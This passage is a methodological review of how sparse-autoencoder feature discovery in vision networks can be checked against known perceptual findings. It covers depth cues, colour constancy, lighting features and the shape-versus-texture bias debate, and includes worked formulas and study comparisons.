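| Cue | Task in DepthCues | DINOv2 | Weakest of 20 networks | Family reported by Fel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | Is the object partly hidden? | 79.9% | 58.4% | None |
| Relative size | Which object is larger in reality? | 83.6% | 68.4% | None |
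| Height in the field | Where is the horizon? | 79.1% | 27.6% | None |
| Perspective | Where is the vanishing point? | 94.5% | 47.5% | Projective geometry |
| Texture gradient | Which patch is nearer? | 80.3% | 66.7% | Local frequency transitions, arguably |
| Shading and shadow | Does the shadow belong to the object? | 84.0% | 61.0% | Shadow |
| Blur | No task | – | – | Local frequency transitions, arguably |

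Perspective and shadow each have an obvious counterpart among the families. The match between frequency transitions and texture gradients is looser. A texture gradient is a gradual change across one surface, whereas Fel and colleagues describe responses to abrupt changes, which could come from the edge of a textured object or from a sharp object in front of a blurred background. They compare the family to high-low frequency detectors and "bokeh" (background blur) features from earlier work. In the appendix, however, they write that the family captures texture gradients. Either reading matches some classical cue, so the match is less informative.

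### The missing families

Researchers can read information about occlusion, size and height from DINOv2, but Fel and colleagues report no family for any of these cues. A simple known-answer test would count this as three failures of the SAE, since DepthCues has largely ruled out that the network lacks the information.

The choice of manipulations is another possible explanation. None of the five is designed to remove occlusion, or to change an object's size or height without changing the rest of the picture. Warping may alter all three cues, but it also distorts perspective. A feature for height in the field might therefore respond weakly to most of the manipulations, or be grouped into the projective-geometry cluster. The analysis was unlikely to reveal a separate family for these cues even if the dictionary contains the features.

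Some DINOv2 features seem relevant to height in the field and occlusion. Three features were active across the whole dataset and encoded whether a patch was at the left, right or bottom of the image. The bottom feature could help a depth probe use height in the field. Other features, which ranked highly for separating objects from their surroundings, respond along object outlines and might help in judging occlusion. Fel and colleagues do not report testing either possibility, and they state that their three families are not exhaustive.

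DepthCues uses nonlinear probes and chooses the best layer for each task, whereas Fel and colleagues use a linear probe to rank features from a single dictionary. Their ranking could easily miss information that only a nonlinear probe can detect or that is mainly in another layer.

### How strong the match is

Fel and colleagues found the families in an exploratory analysis and named them only after inspecting the clusters. They had also chosen several manipulations with particular cues in mind. An experimenter who warps images to distort perspective and then finds a cluster of features sensitive to warping will naturally name it "perspective", whatever else those features have in common. The images that activate a feature provide a further check, but not a fully reliable one, because the dictionary also has "Elsewhere" features, which are active everywhere except on the object they depend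 on.

The manipulations are also imprecise. Median blurring suppresses small shadows but also removes fine texture, which may be why two of the three families are sensitive to it. Global blur softens shadow edges, weakens texture and imitates poor focus. High-pass filtering removes the gradual shading that indicates a surface's shape. Warping changes the lines of perspective and the size, position and texture of objects. A feature's sensitivity to one of these manipulations therefore doesn't identify the cue it responds to.

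Many features did not fit neatly into one family. The main text mentions "some" with mixed sensitivities, while the appendix, which plots the profiles of the top 100 depth features, describes "many" but doesn't state how many belong to each family. Mixed features are not necessarily SAE errors. If people add cues together to judge depth, a network might do the same, and a feature late in the network could represent the combined result. But a reference finding that is consistent with both separate and combined features rules out very little.

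The number of clusters is uncertain too. UMAP preserves local similarities better than the overall arrangement, so gaps between groups on the map can be misleading. When Fel and colleagues instead applied PCA to the directions of the top 500 depth features, they saw two groups, which they suggest may reflect the three families. A random set of 500 directions showed no such structure, so the depth features seem to have some organisation of their own.

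However, that control does not cover the responses to the manipulations. Any large sample of visual features would probably include some sensitive to blur and others sensitive to warping. If 100 features unimportant for depth formed the same three clusters, the clusters would reflect the manipulations and not anything specific to depth. Fel and colleagues do not describe a comparison with such features.

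A stricter test would control the cues in the scene, as Liu and colleagues and Li and colleagues do. Researchers could render the same objects with and without cast shadows, keeping the camera, textures and positions fixed. If the shadow family does represent shadows, its features should change much more than those of the other families. Researchers could then delete the family's contribution to the depth probe and check whether the estimates get worse mainly in scenes where shadows are the only cue. For texture, they could vary the slant of a patterned plane and plot each feature's response, which would show whether the frequency family responds to a gradual change in texture or only to a sharp boundary. In each case, they would have to choose the features and state the expected result before seeing the responses.

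## Colour constancy and the perception of lighting

Colour constancy is the tendency of surfaces to keep roughly the same apparent colour when the illumination changes. For example, a white page reflects quite different light at noon than under a yellowish lamp, but it looks white both times.

The light reaching the eye from a surface is roughly the illumination multiplied by the surface's reflectance, the share of light it reflects at each wavelength. If light is measured in red, green and blue channels, a grey card with reflectance (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) under a yellowish lamp of strength (1.2, 1.0, 0.6) reflects (0.6, 0.5, 0.3). A tan card with reflectance (0.6, 0.5, 0.3) under a neutral lamp of strength (1, 1, 1) reflects the same light. An observer cannot distinguish the two cases from the card alone and has to use the rest of the scene.

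*Human-Aligned Evaluation of a Pixel-wise DNN Color Constancy Model* (Heidari-Gorji, Gil Rodriguez and Gegenfurtner, 2026) describes three ways to achieve colour constancy. An observer can compare a surface with its immediate surroundings, treat the brightest area in the scene as white, or assume that the scene's average colour is grey. People combine these methods in proportions that depend on the scene, the light and the task.

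Computer-vision researchers usually estimate the colour of the light and divide it out, a method called the von Kries correction. In the example, dividing (0.6, 0.5, 0.3) by (1.2, 1.0, 0.6) recovers the grey card's (0.5, 0.5, 0.5). People may not perceive surface colour this way. Heidari-Gorji and colleagues cite several experiments in which observers identified surface colours reliably but judged the colour of the light poorly.

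### Measuring constancy

The same research group ran a virtual-reality experiment in 2024 with ten people in an indoor scene and ten in an outdoor one. Participants memorised a grey lizard under neutral lighting, spent a minute adapting to new lighting, and then picked the matching lizard from five. One of the five, R, had the same reflectance as the original. Another, T, reflected the same light as the original had under the neutral lighting, so a person who did not allow for the change in lighting would pick it. Two lay between T and R, and a person who overcompensated for the change would pick the fifth.

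From these choices the researchers inferred each person's match, M, and calculated the colour constancy index:

index = |T − M| / |T − R|

They measured the distances in CIELAB, a colour space in which distance approximates perceived difference. If T and R are 20 units apart and M lies 15 units from T on the way to R, the index is 15/20, or 75%. An index of 0% means no compensation and 100% means perfect constancy.

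Studies disagree about how good people's colour constancy is. *Deep neural models for color classification and color constancy* (Flachot, Akbarinia and colleagues, 2022) places an index of 0.83 among the higher values measured in people and 0.62 in the upper half, so the typical value is probably no higher than about 0.6. The virtual-reality participants did well when every cue was present, but their index fell by more than 70 percentage points when the researchers recoloured the surroundings to offset the light, so that the scene's average colour no longer revealed it.

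### Networks trained to name surface colours

Flachot and colleagues trained networks on a task that requires colour constancy. They rendered a simple room with six coloured patches on the back wall and one floating object, which had one of 2,115 shapes. The object's surface had one of 1,600 colours from the Munsell system, a set of standard colour chips in which neighbouring chips look about equally different. The light was one of 279 natural illuminations. The network had to identify the object's Munsell chip from the simulated responses of the eye's three types of cone. The light often shifted an object's colour by more than the gap between neighbouring chips, so a network that ignored the light would make many mistakes.

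Their main network, DeepCC, has three convolutional layers followed by two in which every neuron receives input from the whole previous layer. They trained ten copies, which named the chip correctly for 76% of validation images on average, where guessing would give 0.06%. To compare the network with people, they used a version of the index suited to naming:

index = 1 − (error / shift)

The error is the distance in colour space between the chosen chip and the correct one, and the shift is how far the light has moved the correct chip's colour in that space. If the light shifts a chip by 10 units and the network's choice is off by 2 units, the index is 0.8. A negative index means the error is larger than the shift.

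Under four new lights, DeepCC's median index was 1, and three-quarters of the images scored above 0.83. The same architecture trained under a single light mostly scored below zero. DeepCC compensated best for the yellow light (0.86 on average) and worst for the red (0.64). People also notice changes in illumination less often along the blue–yellow direction, in which daylight mostly varies, perhaps because they compensate for them better. Training on natural light was enough to give the network a similar bias.

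Flachot and colleagues then trained a linear probe on each layer of DeepCC. The probes' constancy index rose almost linearly from the first layer to the last. Constancy built up gradually, so a researcher could not expect to find the constancy feature in any one layer. Many physiologists, by contrast, have emphasised early mechanisms, such as adaptation in the cones.

Changing the background showed which cues DeepCC used. Without the six patches, the median index fell to 0.62. When the patches had the colours they would have under neutral light, the index fell to 0.22. When the researchers pasted the object into a room lit entirely by neutral light, the index fell below zero, and DeepCC did no better than the network trained under one light.

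In a preprint of the study, *Deep Neural Models for color discrimination and color constancy*, Flachot, Akbarinia and colleagues (2020) also removed the background, and the median index was −3.9. This means the error was almost five times the shift, far more than a failure to compensate would produce. Objects against black were probably too unlike the training images for the result to be much evidence about constancy. The published paper omits this condition.

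The networks relied on different cues. Hiding the red patch lowered accuracy by 22% in one copy of a network and by only 2.3% in another, although the copies differed only in the randomness of their training. Four other architectures had a median index of 1.0 with or without the patches. They also failed when the whole room had the wrong light, so they must have been using other cues in the background.

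### A human-like colour space, in one network

To examine how the networks represent colours, Flachot and colleagues also measured how much each layer's average activations differed between every pair of 330 chips. For each layer, they arranged the chips in three dimensions so that the distances between them reflected these differences. They then aligned this arrangement with the Munsell system, which orders colours by hue, lightness and colourfulness.

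In DeepCC, the fit rose from 63% of the variance in the first layer to 91% in the fourth. The input cone responses already fit at 66%, so training accounts for at most about 25 points of the fourth layer's 91%. The result is still interesting because the training task treated naming a neighbouring chip as just as wrong as naming one of the opposite hue.

The other architectures named colours more accurately than DeepCC, but their best fit to a human-like colour space in any layer was 53%. Flachot and colleagues conclude that such a space is not necessary for constancy. This is a problem for a known-answer test, because a team that expected to find directions for hue and lightness in any colour-constant network might be right about DeepCC but wrong about the more accurate networks.

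### A network in the lizard experiment

Heidari-Gorji and colleagues made a more direct comparison by running the virtual-reality experiment on a network that predicts the reflectance of every pixel. They retrained the second half of the network on the undisturbed scenes, using the true reflectances from the renderer, and then tested the network on scenes in which one cue was misleading. To disrupt the surround cue, for example, they placed the lizards on a leaf whose reflected colour stayed the same under every light. The table gives the change in the index from the undisturbed scene, in percentage points.

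| Cue disrupted | People, indoors | Network, indoors | People, outdoors | Network, outdoors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate surround | −24 | −17 | −14 | −16 |
| Brightest area | −8 | 0 | −1 | −11 |
| Scene average, by adding objects | −23 | −37 | −14 | −64 |
| Scene average, by recolouring the scene | −76 | −87 | −73 | −78 |

The network trained on undisturbed scenes, so its high scores there are unsurprising. The pattern of its losses in the other scenes is better evidence of similarity to people, and it broadly matches the human pattern except when the researchers added objects. They note that the network's estimates for the five lizards were then so close together that the index became unstable. On a scale where 1 is the level of agreement among people, the network scored 0.76 for agreement with the human data, compared with about 0.57 for the best classical algorithm.

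One of those algorithms, Gray World, shows why an average index can be misleading. It assumes that the scene's average colour is grey, but the outdoor scene is full of grass and trees, so its average is green. This happened to raise the algorithm's scores under green and yellow light to between 117 and 123%. Under blue and red light it scored below 15%. The average of these scores looks reasonable, although the algorithm was wrong under every light.

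Heidari-Gorji and colleagues suggest that their network, like people, compares surfaces with one another instead of estimating the light. The pattern of losses fits this idea, but they did not look inside the network for features that make such comparisons.

### Lighting and shadow blocks in DINOv3

In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel and colleagues looked for features that represent the lighting itself, not constancy. They trained a block-sparse featurizer, which represents each feature with a small group of directions, on the last layer of DINOv3. They then rendered twelve three-dimensional models, including a rabbit, a cow and a teapot, while moving the sun around each one and raising it from 15° to 90° above the horizon.

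They ranked the blocks by how closely each one's contribution varied with the lighting across all twelve models. Of the two blocks that stood out, one tracked luminance, the amount of sunlight reaching the object, and the other tracked the amount of cast shadow in the image. Both were active on every model. At every elevation, the norm of the luminance block followed the renderer's luminance curve as the sun moved around the object. Within an image, the norm showed where the lit regions were, and the block's internal coordinates ordered them by degree of illumination.

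Fel and colleagues chose these blocks because they vary with the lighting, so that variation is weaker evidence than it looks. If 10,000 blocks had nothing to do with lighting and each supplied twelve independent measurements, the best of them would typically show a correlation of about 0.9, positive or negative, by chance alone. The real experiment had many more than twelve images, although neighbouring sun positions produce similar images and so add less information than their number suggests. Smooth agreement across twelve objects and several elevations is unlikely to be luck, but Fel and colleagues report no measure of fit and no test on objects that were not used in the selection. A simple safeguard would have been to choose the blocks using six of the objects and test them on the other six.

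A more serious possibility is that the luminance block tracks the brightness of the image rather than the lighting. If only the sun moves, a patch of the object gets brighter exactly when more light falls on it, so a block that responds to any bright patch would give the same results. Changing the paint would separate the two explanations. A surface with reflectance 0.8 in light of strength 0.5 reflects 0.4, and so does a surface with reflectance 0.4 in light of strength 1. A brightness feature should respond equally to both, while a lighting feature should respond more strongly to the second. Researchers could test the shadow block similarly, by painting a dark patch where a shadow would fall.

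Fel and colleagues also write that an SAE would split the lighting into many directions. Their tests with planted features make this plausible, but they report no SAE results for the rendered objects.

### Physical answers and perceptual answers

The known answer in the DINOv3 experiment is physical because the renderer sets the sun's position, so researchers know exactly how much light reaches the object without asking anyone what it looks like. Constancy is a fact about human judgment, which can differ greatly from the physical answer. If a person scores 90% in the undisturbed indoor scene and recolouring the scene lowers the score by the average 76 points, the new score is 14%. The physically correct match is still R, at 100%, but a model of human vision should now choose something close to T.

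A physical answer is more certain and lets researchers vary one property at a time, but it does not show whether representing that property would be useful to the network. The human findings don't settle this for lighting either. If people can recognise surface colours while misjudging the light, a network with human-like perception might have no accurate feature for the light. The luminance block cannot count as a match with human colour constancy, because it changes with the illumination and a colour-constant feature should not. Fel and colleagues moved the sun but did not vary its colour, so their experiment did not test colour constancy even indirectly.

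### Why constancy does not name a feature

Constancy describes what stays the same in a person's judgments, and quite different mechanisms can produce it. A researcher therefore has less idea what to look for in a tool's output than with an orientation tuning curve, which describes how one cell responds.

A simple example has one colour channel and three surfaces: a target that reflects 0.5 of the light, a background that reflects 0.25, and a white sheet that reflects all of it. When the light drops from 1 to 0.6, the surfaces send 0.3, 0.15 and 0.6 to the eye. Under both lights, a network that divides the target by its background gets 2, and one that divides the target by the brightest surface gets 0.5. Both networks are perfectly constant, but only the second has anything like a feature for the strength of the light. Disrupting a cue distinguishes them. If the background is made to send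 0.25 under the dimmer light as well, the first network's output falls from 2 to 1.2, while the second's stays at 0.5.

The pattern of losses in the lizard experiment is thus a more specific reference finding than the index alone, because it indicates which cues matter. However, it doesn't determine how a network represents them. On a logarithmic scale, the light from a surface is s + l, where s stands for the surface and l for the illumination. Suppose a network has one feature with strength s + l and another with strength l. Both change with the illumination, but the next layer can recover s by subtracting the second from the first. A tool that reported these two features would have described the network correctly without listing any colour-constant features.

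Invariance to the colour of the light is also too weak a test of colour constancy. A feature for whiskers will hardly change when the light turns from blue to yellow, but only because it doesn't respond to colour. A useful test has to check that a feature responds to the colour of the surface but not to the colour of the light.

### What a proper test would need

A limited search of preprints from 2025 and 2026 turned up no study that scores a feature-discovery tool against human constancy data, though one may exist. The nearest result, *Emergence of unique hues from sparse coding of color in natural scenes* (2026), applies sparse coding to colours rather than to a network's activations, and concerns unique hues, such as a yellow that looks neither reddish nor greenish.

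Anyone designing such a study would first have to establish that the network is colour constant, because networks trained on ordinary photographs may not be. Flachot and colleagues point out in their preprint that the pictures in ImageNet, a standard training collection, come from uncalibrated cameras that have presumably already corrected the white balance. If the camera has removed much of the light's colour, learning to do the same would improve the network's performance less.

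The researchers could then render the same objects in many combinations of paint and light, and calculate an index for each feature. They would record a feature's response to a grey object under neutral light, switch to blue light, and find the paint that now produces the same response. If that paint lies three-quarters of the way from T to R, the feature's index is 75%. A feature that ignores colour would respond the same way to every paint, so it would have no definite match and they would exclude it. For groups of features, like s + l and l above, they would need to fit a small probe to the group and calculate the index from the probe's output.

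Next, they would disrupt the cues one at a time, as in the lizard experiment, and measure the losses for both the network and its features. The tool's features should account for the network's own losses, whether or not these resemble the human ones. If recolouring the scene lowers the network's score by 30 points and people's by 76, features that also lose 30 describe the network well. The human data would show how closely the network resembles people, but not whether the tool works.

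The last step would be to delete the features that seem responsible for constancy and repeat the measurement. If the network uses them, its constancy index should fall much more than its ability to name colours under neutral light.

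## Shape bias and texture bias

Young children who learn a name for an unfamiliar object usually extend it to other objects of the same shape, a preference psychologists call shape bias. In the experiment that established it, Barbara Landau, Linda Smith and Susan Jones (1988) showed children a wooden object, called it a "dax", and asked which other objects were daxes too. According to Scientific American's *For Word Learning, Size Matters If You're A Dog*, some of the other objects had the same shape but a different size, some were made of cloth or sponge instead of wood, and some had the same size and texture but a different shape. The children chose the objects with the same shape. A grant abstract in the grant database Grantome gives the same result for two- and three-year-olds and for adults.

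*Changes in Visual Object Recognition Precede the Shape Bias in Early Noun Learning* points out that the objects in the standard task have very simple shapes and that the right answer has exactly the same shape as the original. Success therefore shows that a child knows shape usually matters more than colour or texture for naming things, but it doesn't show that the child has a detailed representation of shape.

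The shape bias also depends on experience. Zuniga-Montanez, Kita and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond the Shape of Things*, write that adults typically extend a new name to objects with the same function. For seven weeks, they named objects for twelve 17-month-olds while demonstrating the objects' functions, and these infants began to extend names by function as well. Twelve other infants, who saw the same objects without names or demonstrations, did not.

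Shape bias describes what people choose in a particular task. It has become the best-known comparison between human and machine vision, but researchers now disagree about what the comparison showed.

### The cue-conflict test

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) showed people and networks images whose shape and texture came from different categories, such as a cat with elephant skin. They made 1,280 of these images with style transfer, an algorithm that repaints one picture with the local patterns of another. The shapes came from 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, and the textures from 48 close-ups or crowded pictures. The researchers used only source pictures that all four of their networks recognised.

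Ten people saw each image for a fifth of a second, followed by a burst of visual noise, and then had a second and a half to click on one of 16 category icons. The instructions asked what object they saw and mentioned neither shape nor texture. In 80 of the images, shape and texture happened to belong to the same category, so the researchers left these out. For the rest, they calculated

shape bias = shape choices / (shape choices + texture choices)

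People had a shape bias of 95.9%, compared with 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. All four models are convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. GoogLeNet is another name for InceptionV1, the network with the curve detectors.

In a control experiment, Geirhos and colleagues told another ten people to ignore the textures, and the results barely changed. Ten more people, told to ignore the shapes, still chose the shape category for a substantial share of the images.

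Geirhos and colleagues attributed the networks' preference to the training data. They tested networks that processed only patches of 9 × 9 pixels, too small to contain the shape of a whole object. The correct ImageNet label was still among these networks' top five predictions 70% of the time, so a network can do well on ImageNet without learning much about overall shape. When the researchers repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, this top-five accuracy dropped to 10%. A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted pictures had a shape bias of 81%.

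Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, obtained a similar shift by changing training in less artificial ways. They distorted colours, added blur and noise, cropped the training pictures less severely and trained for longer. This raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 19.5% to 62.2%, but lowered its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures from 76.6% to 71.1%. A team that wants to use texture bias as a known answer would therefore need to measure it in the network under study, since another network with the same architecture may have the opposite preference.

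### Problems with the images and the ratio

The shape-bias formula excludes answers that match neither the shape nor the texture category of an image. Hermann and colleagues report the rates of shape and texture answers separately. Their baseline ResNet-50 chose the shape category for 11.7% of the images and the texture category for 48.4%, which gives a shape bias of 19.5%. It chose neither category for the remaining 40%.

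Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, object that a network with 8% shape choices and 2% texture choices gets the same shape bias score as one with 80% and 20%, even though the second recognises both cues far better. A less extreme case occurred when Hermann and colleagues tested an AlexNet trained with labels and another trained to match altered copies of the same picture. Their shape biases were 29.8% and 29.9%, but the network trained with labels was better at both cues, with 17.5% shape and 41.2% texture choices against 12.6% and 29.5%.

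Kim and colleagues also think that style transfer does not separate the cues properly. Outlines often survive in what is supposed to be pure texture. The balance between the cues varies too, so that a keyboard repainted with elephant skin may no longer look like a keyboard at all. They asked 22 people to name both the shape and the texture category of images from the cue-conflict set, and measured agreement between people with Fleiss' kappa:

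κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

P is the observed rate of agreement and Pₑ is the rate expected by chance. If people agree 60% of the time and would agree 20% of the time by guessing, κ is 0.5.

| Images | Human accuracy | Agreement (κ) |
|---|---|---|
| Cue-conflict, shape | 78% | 0.73 |
| Cue-conflict, texture | 42% | 0.29 |
| REFINED-BIAS, shape | 99% | 0.98 |
| REFINED-BIAS, texture | 87% | 0.80 |

Geirhos and colleagues thought that people who were told to ignore shape found it extremely difficult to do so. But if people can identify fewer than half of the textures even when asked to, part of the apparent preference for shape in the human result of 95.9% may reflect which cue they could recognise.

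The measured shape bias also depends on which labels count. ImageNet networks choose among 1,000 categories, but the cue-conflict test considers only a few of them, so a network whose best guess is "rabbit" might get credit for its second guess, "cat". Kim and colleagues report that convolutional networks, on average, identified 4% of the shapes and 21% of the textures when all labels counted, but 20% and 30% when the labels were restricted. Putting these averages into the formula gives a shape bias of 16% with all labels and 40% with the restricted set.

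Kim and colleagues propose a benchmark called REFINED-BIAS instead. It has 6,000 images from 20 categories, ten that people recognise mainly by shape, such as hourglasses, and ten that they recognise mainly by texture, such as strawberries. Each image contains only one cue. The shape images show white contours on black, and the texture images consist of rearranged patches from inside the object. A network's sensitivity to each cue is the average of 1/r, where r is the rank of the correct label among all the network's guesses. If the correct label ranks first, second and tenth on three images, the sensitivity is (1 + 0.5 + 0.1)/3, or 0.53.

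These images are easier to recognise, and separate sensitivities are more informative than a ratio. ResNet-50's preference for texture also drops from 77% on the cue-conflict images to 49% on REFINED-BIAS, which means almost no preference.

However, REFINED-BIAS no longer puts shape and texture cues in conflict. It compares how well a network recognises hourglasses from their outlines with how well it recognises strawberries from their surfaces, so a difference could come from the categories rather than the cues. Kim and colleagues validated the benchmark mainly by checking that training methods designed to encourage shape use raised its shape scores. This check is reasonable, but it assumes that the methods work as intended.

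### Removing one cue at a time

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) makes some of the same criticisms of the cue-conflict images and adds two others. Style transfer spreads the texture over the background as well as the object, so the texture category covers more of the image. The people in the original experiment answered by clicking on icons, which show outlines and may have biased them toward shape.

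Their alternative was to suppress one cue in an ordinary photograph and measure how much accuracy remained. To disrupt global shape, they cut the picture into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the pieces. To disrupt local shape, they used a 6 × 6 grid, which also breaks up the parts of an object. They reduced texture with a bilateral filter, which smooths surfaces while keeping strong edges, and removed colour by converting the picture to greyscale. Twenty people took part, and this time they answered by clicking on written category names. The table gives the remaining accuracy as a percentage of accuracy on the original photographs.

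| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| CLIP vision transformer | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

The standard ResNet-50 kept about 80% of its accuracy when the images had little texture, but only 28% when their local shapes were broken up. Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape and are not inherently biased toward texture. CLIP, which learned from captioned images, came closest to people in every column.

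The same table also supports a more traditional interpretation. When texture was reduced, the standard ResNet-50 lost about 20% of its accuracy and people lost about 2%, a tenfold difference. When local shape was disrupted, the network's loss was only three times as large as people's. These ratios are rough because the human scores are so close to 100%, but the network seems unusually sensitive to texture by human standards.

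The comparison between columns is less reliable because the manipulations differ in strength. By Burgert and colleagues' own measurements, bilateral filtering left about 52% of the texture in a picture, while shuffling the pieces of a 6 × 6 grid left 18% of the shape. A network that relied equally on both cues would probably lose more accuracy from the shuffling than from the filtering. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that their methods reduce cues without eliminating them, and that shuffling adds artificial edges between the pieces.

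Kim and colleagues criticise the suppression test too. They say it does not fully account for low-level texture cues and did not detect the expected shift toward shape in networks trained on pictures with misleading textures.

### Matching the damage

*Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (Jiang, Luo and colleagues, July 2026) tries to correct for the difference in strength. The paper points out that measures of shape like those used by Burgert and colleagues can mislead, because moving a whole picture sideways by five pixels lowers its shape scores considerably without making the object harder for anyone to recognise.

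They propose to measure how much a manipulation blurs the distinctions between categories. They describe each picture with a fixed set of wavelet features, which record how brightness and colour vary at different scales and in different parts of the picture. They then calculate J, the scatter between the 16 category averages divided by the scatter of pictures within each category. The damage done by a manipulation is the semantic degradation index:

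SDI = 1 − J(manipulated) / J(original)

If J falls from 2 to 1.5, the SDI is 0.25. To compare two manipulations fairly, one measures the accuracy that a network retains under each at the same SDI.

Jiang and colleagues used Gaussian blur to reduce texture and replaced the shuffling with grid distortion, which bends the picture smoothly. They varied the strength of both. At matched SDI, all five convolutional networks they tested lost more accuracy from blur than from distortion. This reverses the conclusion of Burgert and colleagues and supports the older view that such networks depend more on texture than on shape.

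The matching may not be the only reason for the reversal, because Jiang and colleagues also changed both manipulations. In a pilot comparison at a single pair of settings, before any matching, the five networks kept less accuracy on average under blur (68%) than under distortion (72%). Gaussian blur also removes some shape along with texture. At the pilot setting, it left 79% of the shape by one measure and 57% by another.

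The SDI may overstate the damage done by distortion, because its wavelet features depend on where things are in the picture. Bending a picture may change those features a good deal even when the categories remain easy to tell apart. A distortion with the same SDI as a blur would then be the milder of the two. Jiang and colleagues accept that their result depends on the manipulations, networks, dataset and wavelet features they chose. They also measured accuracy only in networks, so their experiment doesn't show how people would compare at matched damage.

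### What survives of the texture-bias result

Jiang and colleagues argue that the results of the cue-conflict test and the suppression tests can be consistent. The cue-conflict test measures which cue determines the response when shape and texture indicate different categories. The suppression tests measure how much recognition worsens when one cue is weakened.

A toy network shows how both results can be true at once. Suppose its score for each category is 0.3 times the evidence from shape plus 0.7 times the evidence from texture, and it chooses the category with the highest score. A cat with elephant skin scores 0.3 for "cat" and 0.7 for "elephant". The network chooses the texture category for every image like this, so its shape bias is zero. An ordinary cat scores 1 for "cat", which falls to 0.3 if we remove the texture completely or 0.7 if we remove the shape. Every other category scores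 0, so the network is right in both cases. The suppression test would therefore show that the network relies on neither cue, because either one is enough to classify an ordinary photograph.

Real networks are noisier than this, but the same redundancy probably affects the suppression results. Burgert and colleagues chose most of their photographs from those that a ResNet-50 classified with the greatest confidence, and such photographs are likely to contain several good cues.

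Researchers still use the conflict test to measure whether shape or texture has more influence, and it still shows a difference between people and ordinary convolutional networks. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) reports that people rely heavily on shape and traditional convolutional networks on texture, with generative models closer to people. It also finds that the preference varies a great deal across kinds of objects. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) used a different set of conflict images and found that standard networks mostly relied on texture, while networks that also learned from language shifted toward shape.

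The suppression test also shows a difference between people and networks, because shuffling the pieces reduced the standard ResNet-50's performance far more than people's. Neither kind of test supports the stronger claim that convolutional networks in general rely only on texture.

### Encoded and used

Even a perfect measurement of shape bias would be a weak reference finding for a feature-discovery tool. Shape bias describes a network's final decision, whereas the tool lists what a layer represents, and a layer can represent something that has little effect on the decision. In the toy network, a linear probe could read the shape evidence perfectly from the layer before the output, although shape never determines the decision when it conflicts with texture.

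Hermann and colleagues tested this by freezing AlexNet and ResNet-50, recording their activations on the cue-conflict images, and training linear classifiers on those activations to identify either the shape or the texture category. Guessing would be correct about 6% of the time. From AlexNet's last convolutional layer, the classifiers identified 77.9% of the shapes and 65.6% of the textures. Shape was thus easier to decode than texture, even though AlexNet's shape bias was only 37.5%. For ResNet-50, the figures were 66.2% for shape and 80.9% for texture.

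In both networks, shape information became harder to read in the steps closer to the output. Hermann and colleagues suggest that the final classification layers remove it. A team that applied an SAE to AlexNet's last convolutional layer should therefore expect to find shape information there, whichever the network favors when shape and texture conflict.

In *Shape or Texture*, Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021) estimated how many of a layer's dimensions encode shape and how many encode texture. They repainted photographs with several textures and compared a network's activations on pairs of images that shared either a shape (the same photograph in two textures) or a texture (two photographs in the same texture). A neuron counts toward shape if its activations correlate strongly across the same-shape pairs. Of the 2,048 dimensions in the last stage of an ordinary ResNet-50, they attributed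 349 to shape, 692 to texture and the rest to neither. Training on repainted pictures changed the shape count to 536 and the texture count to 477.

The method that produced the figure of 349 also attributed 276 dimensions to shape in a network that processes only 9 × 9-pixel patches and so cannot respond to the outline of a whole object. Most of the 349 may therefore reflect local contours, or a minimum that the method returns even when a network does not encode shape. The differences between networks are more informative than the totals.

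Islam and colleagues also trained a small module to draw an object's silhouette from the frozen activations of an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50. The module's drawings scored 79.8 on a measure of overlap with the true silhouette. Training the whole network for the task raised the score only to 82.2, while a network with random weights reached 58.0. So a network that mostly classifies by texture when texture and shape conflict still contains almost as much information about silhouettes as one trained to outline objects.

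In another experiment, they kept only the neurons most specific to shape or only those most specific to texture, and retrained the module. The texture neurons produced better silhouettes for the ImageNet-trained network, while the shape neurons did so for a network trained on repainted pictures. This experiment comes closer to testing which information the network uses, because it removes part of the representation. But it measures what a newly trained module can do with the remaining neurons, not how the original network classifies objects. It also shows that a neuron labelled "texture" can carry a lot of information about shape.

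### A tool that finds shape features

Suppose a team trains an SAE on the last convolutional layer of a standard ResNet-50 and examines 1,000 of its features. The team labels 400 as shape, 350 as texture and 250 as something else.

A reviewer in 2019 would probably have been suspicious of the 400 shape features, because the best-known study of the time had concluded that such networks recognise objects by texture. The features would have looked like a failure of the SAE or wishful labelling by the team. In late 2025, a reviewer who had read Burgert and colleagues might have taken the same list as a success and wondered instead why there were so many texture features. After July 2026, a reader of Jiang and colleagues could have returned to the original suspicion, even though the network, the SAE and the list of features had not changed.

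All three reviewers would be making the same mistake, because none of these studies predicts how many shape features a layer should contain. The number of features also doesn't measure their influence. One texture feature with a large weight could affect the output more than dozens of shape features, and an SAE with a larger dictionary might split one property into more features, as seems to have happened with the curves in InceptionV1.

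The labels are uncertain too, because researchers define the cues differently. Islam and colleagues count only an object's silhouette as shape, while Geirhos and colleagues also include its internal contours. For man-made objects, Geirhos and colleagues often used a crowd of identical objects as the texture, so their "bottle texture" is a photograph of many bottles. A feature that responds to the outline of a bottle would be active on that texture and could lead the network to make a choice that the test counts as texture-based. Whether an interpretability team should label this a shape feature or a texture feature would depend on whose definition it adopted.

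The team could learn more by testing the 400 features directly. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) recommends treating SAE features as hypotheses for controlled experiments. The team could check the labels with image pairs like those of Islam and colleagues. A shape feature should respond similarly to a cat with fur and a cat with elephant skin, but differently to a cat and a car that both have elephant skin.

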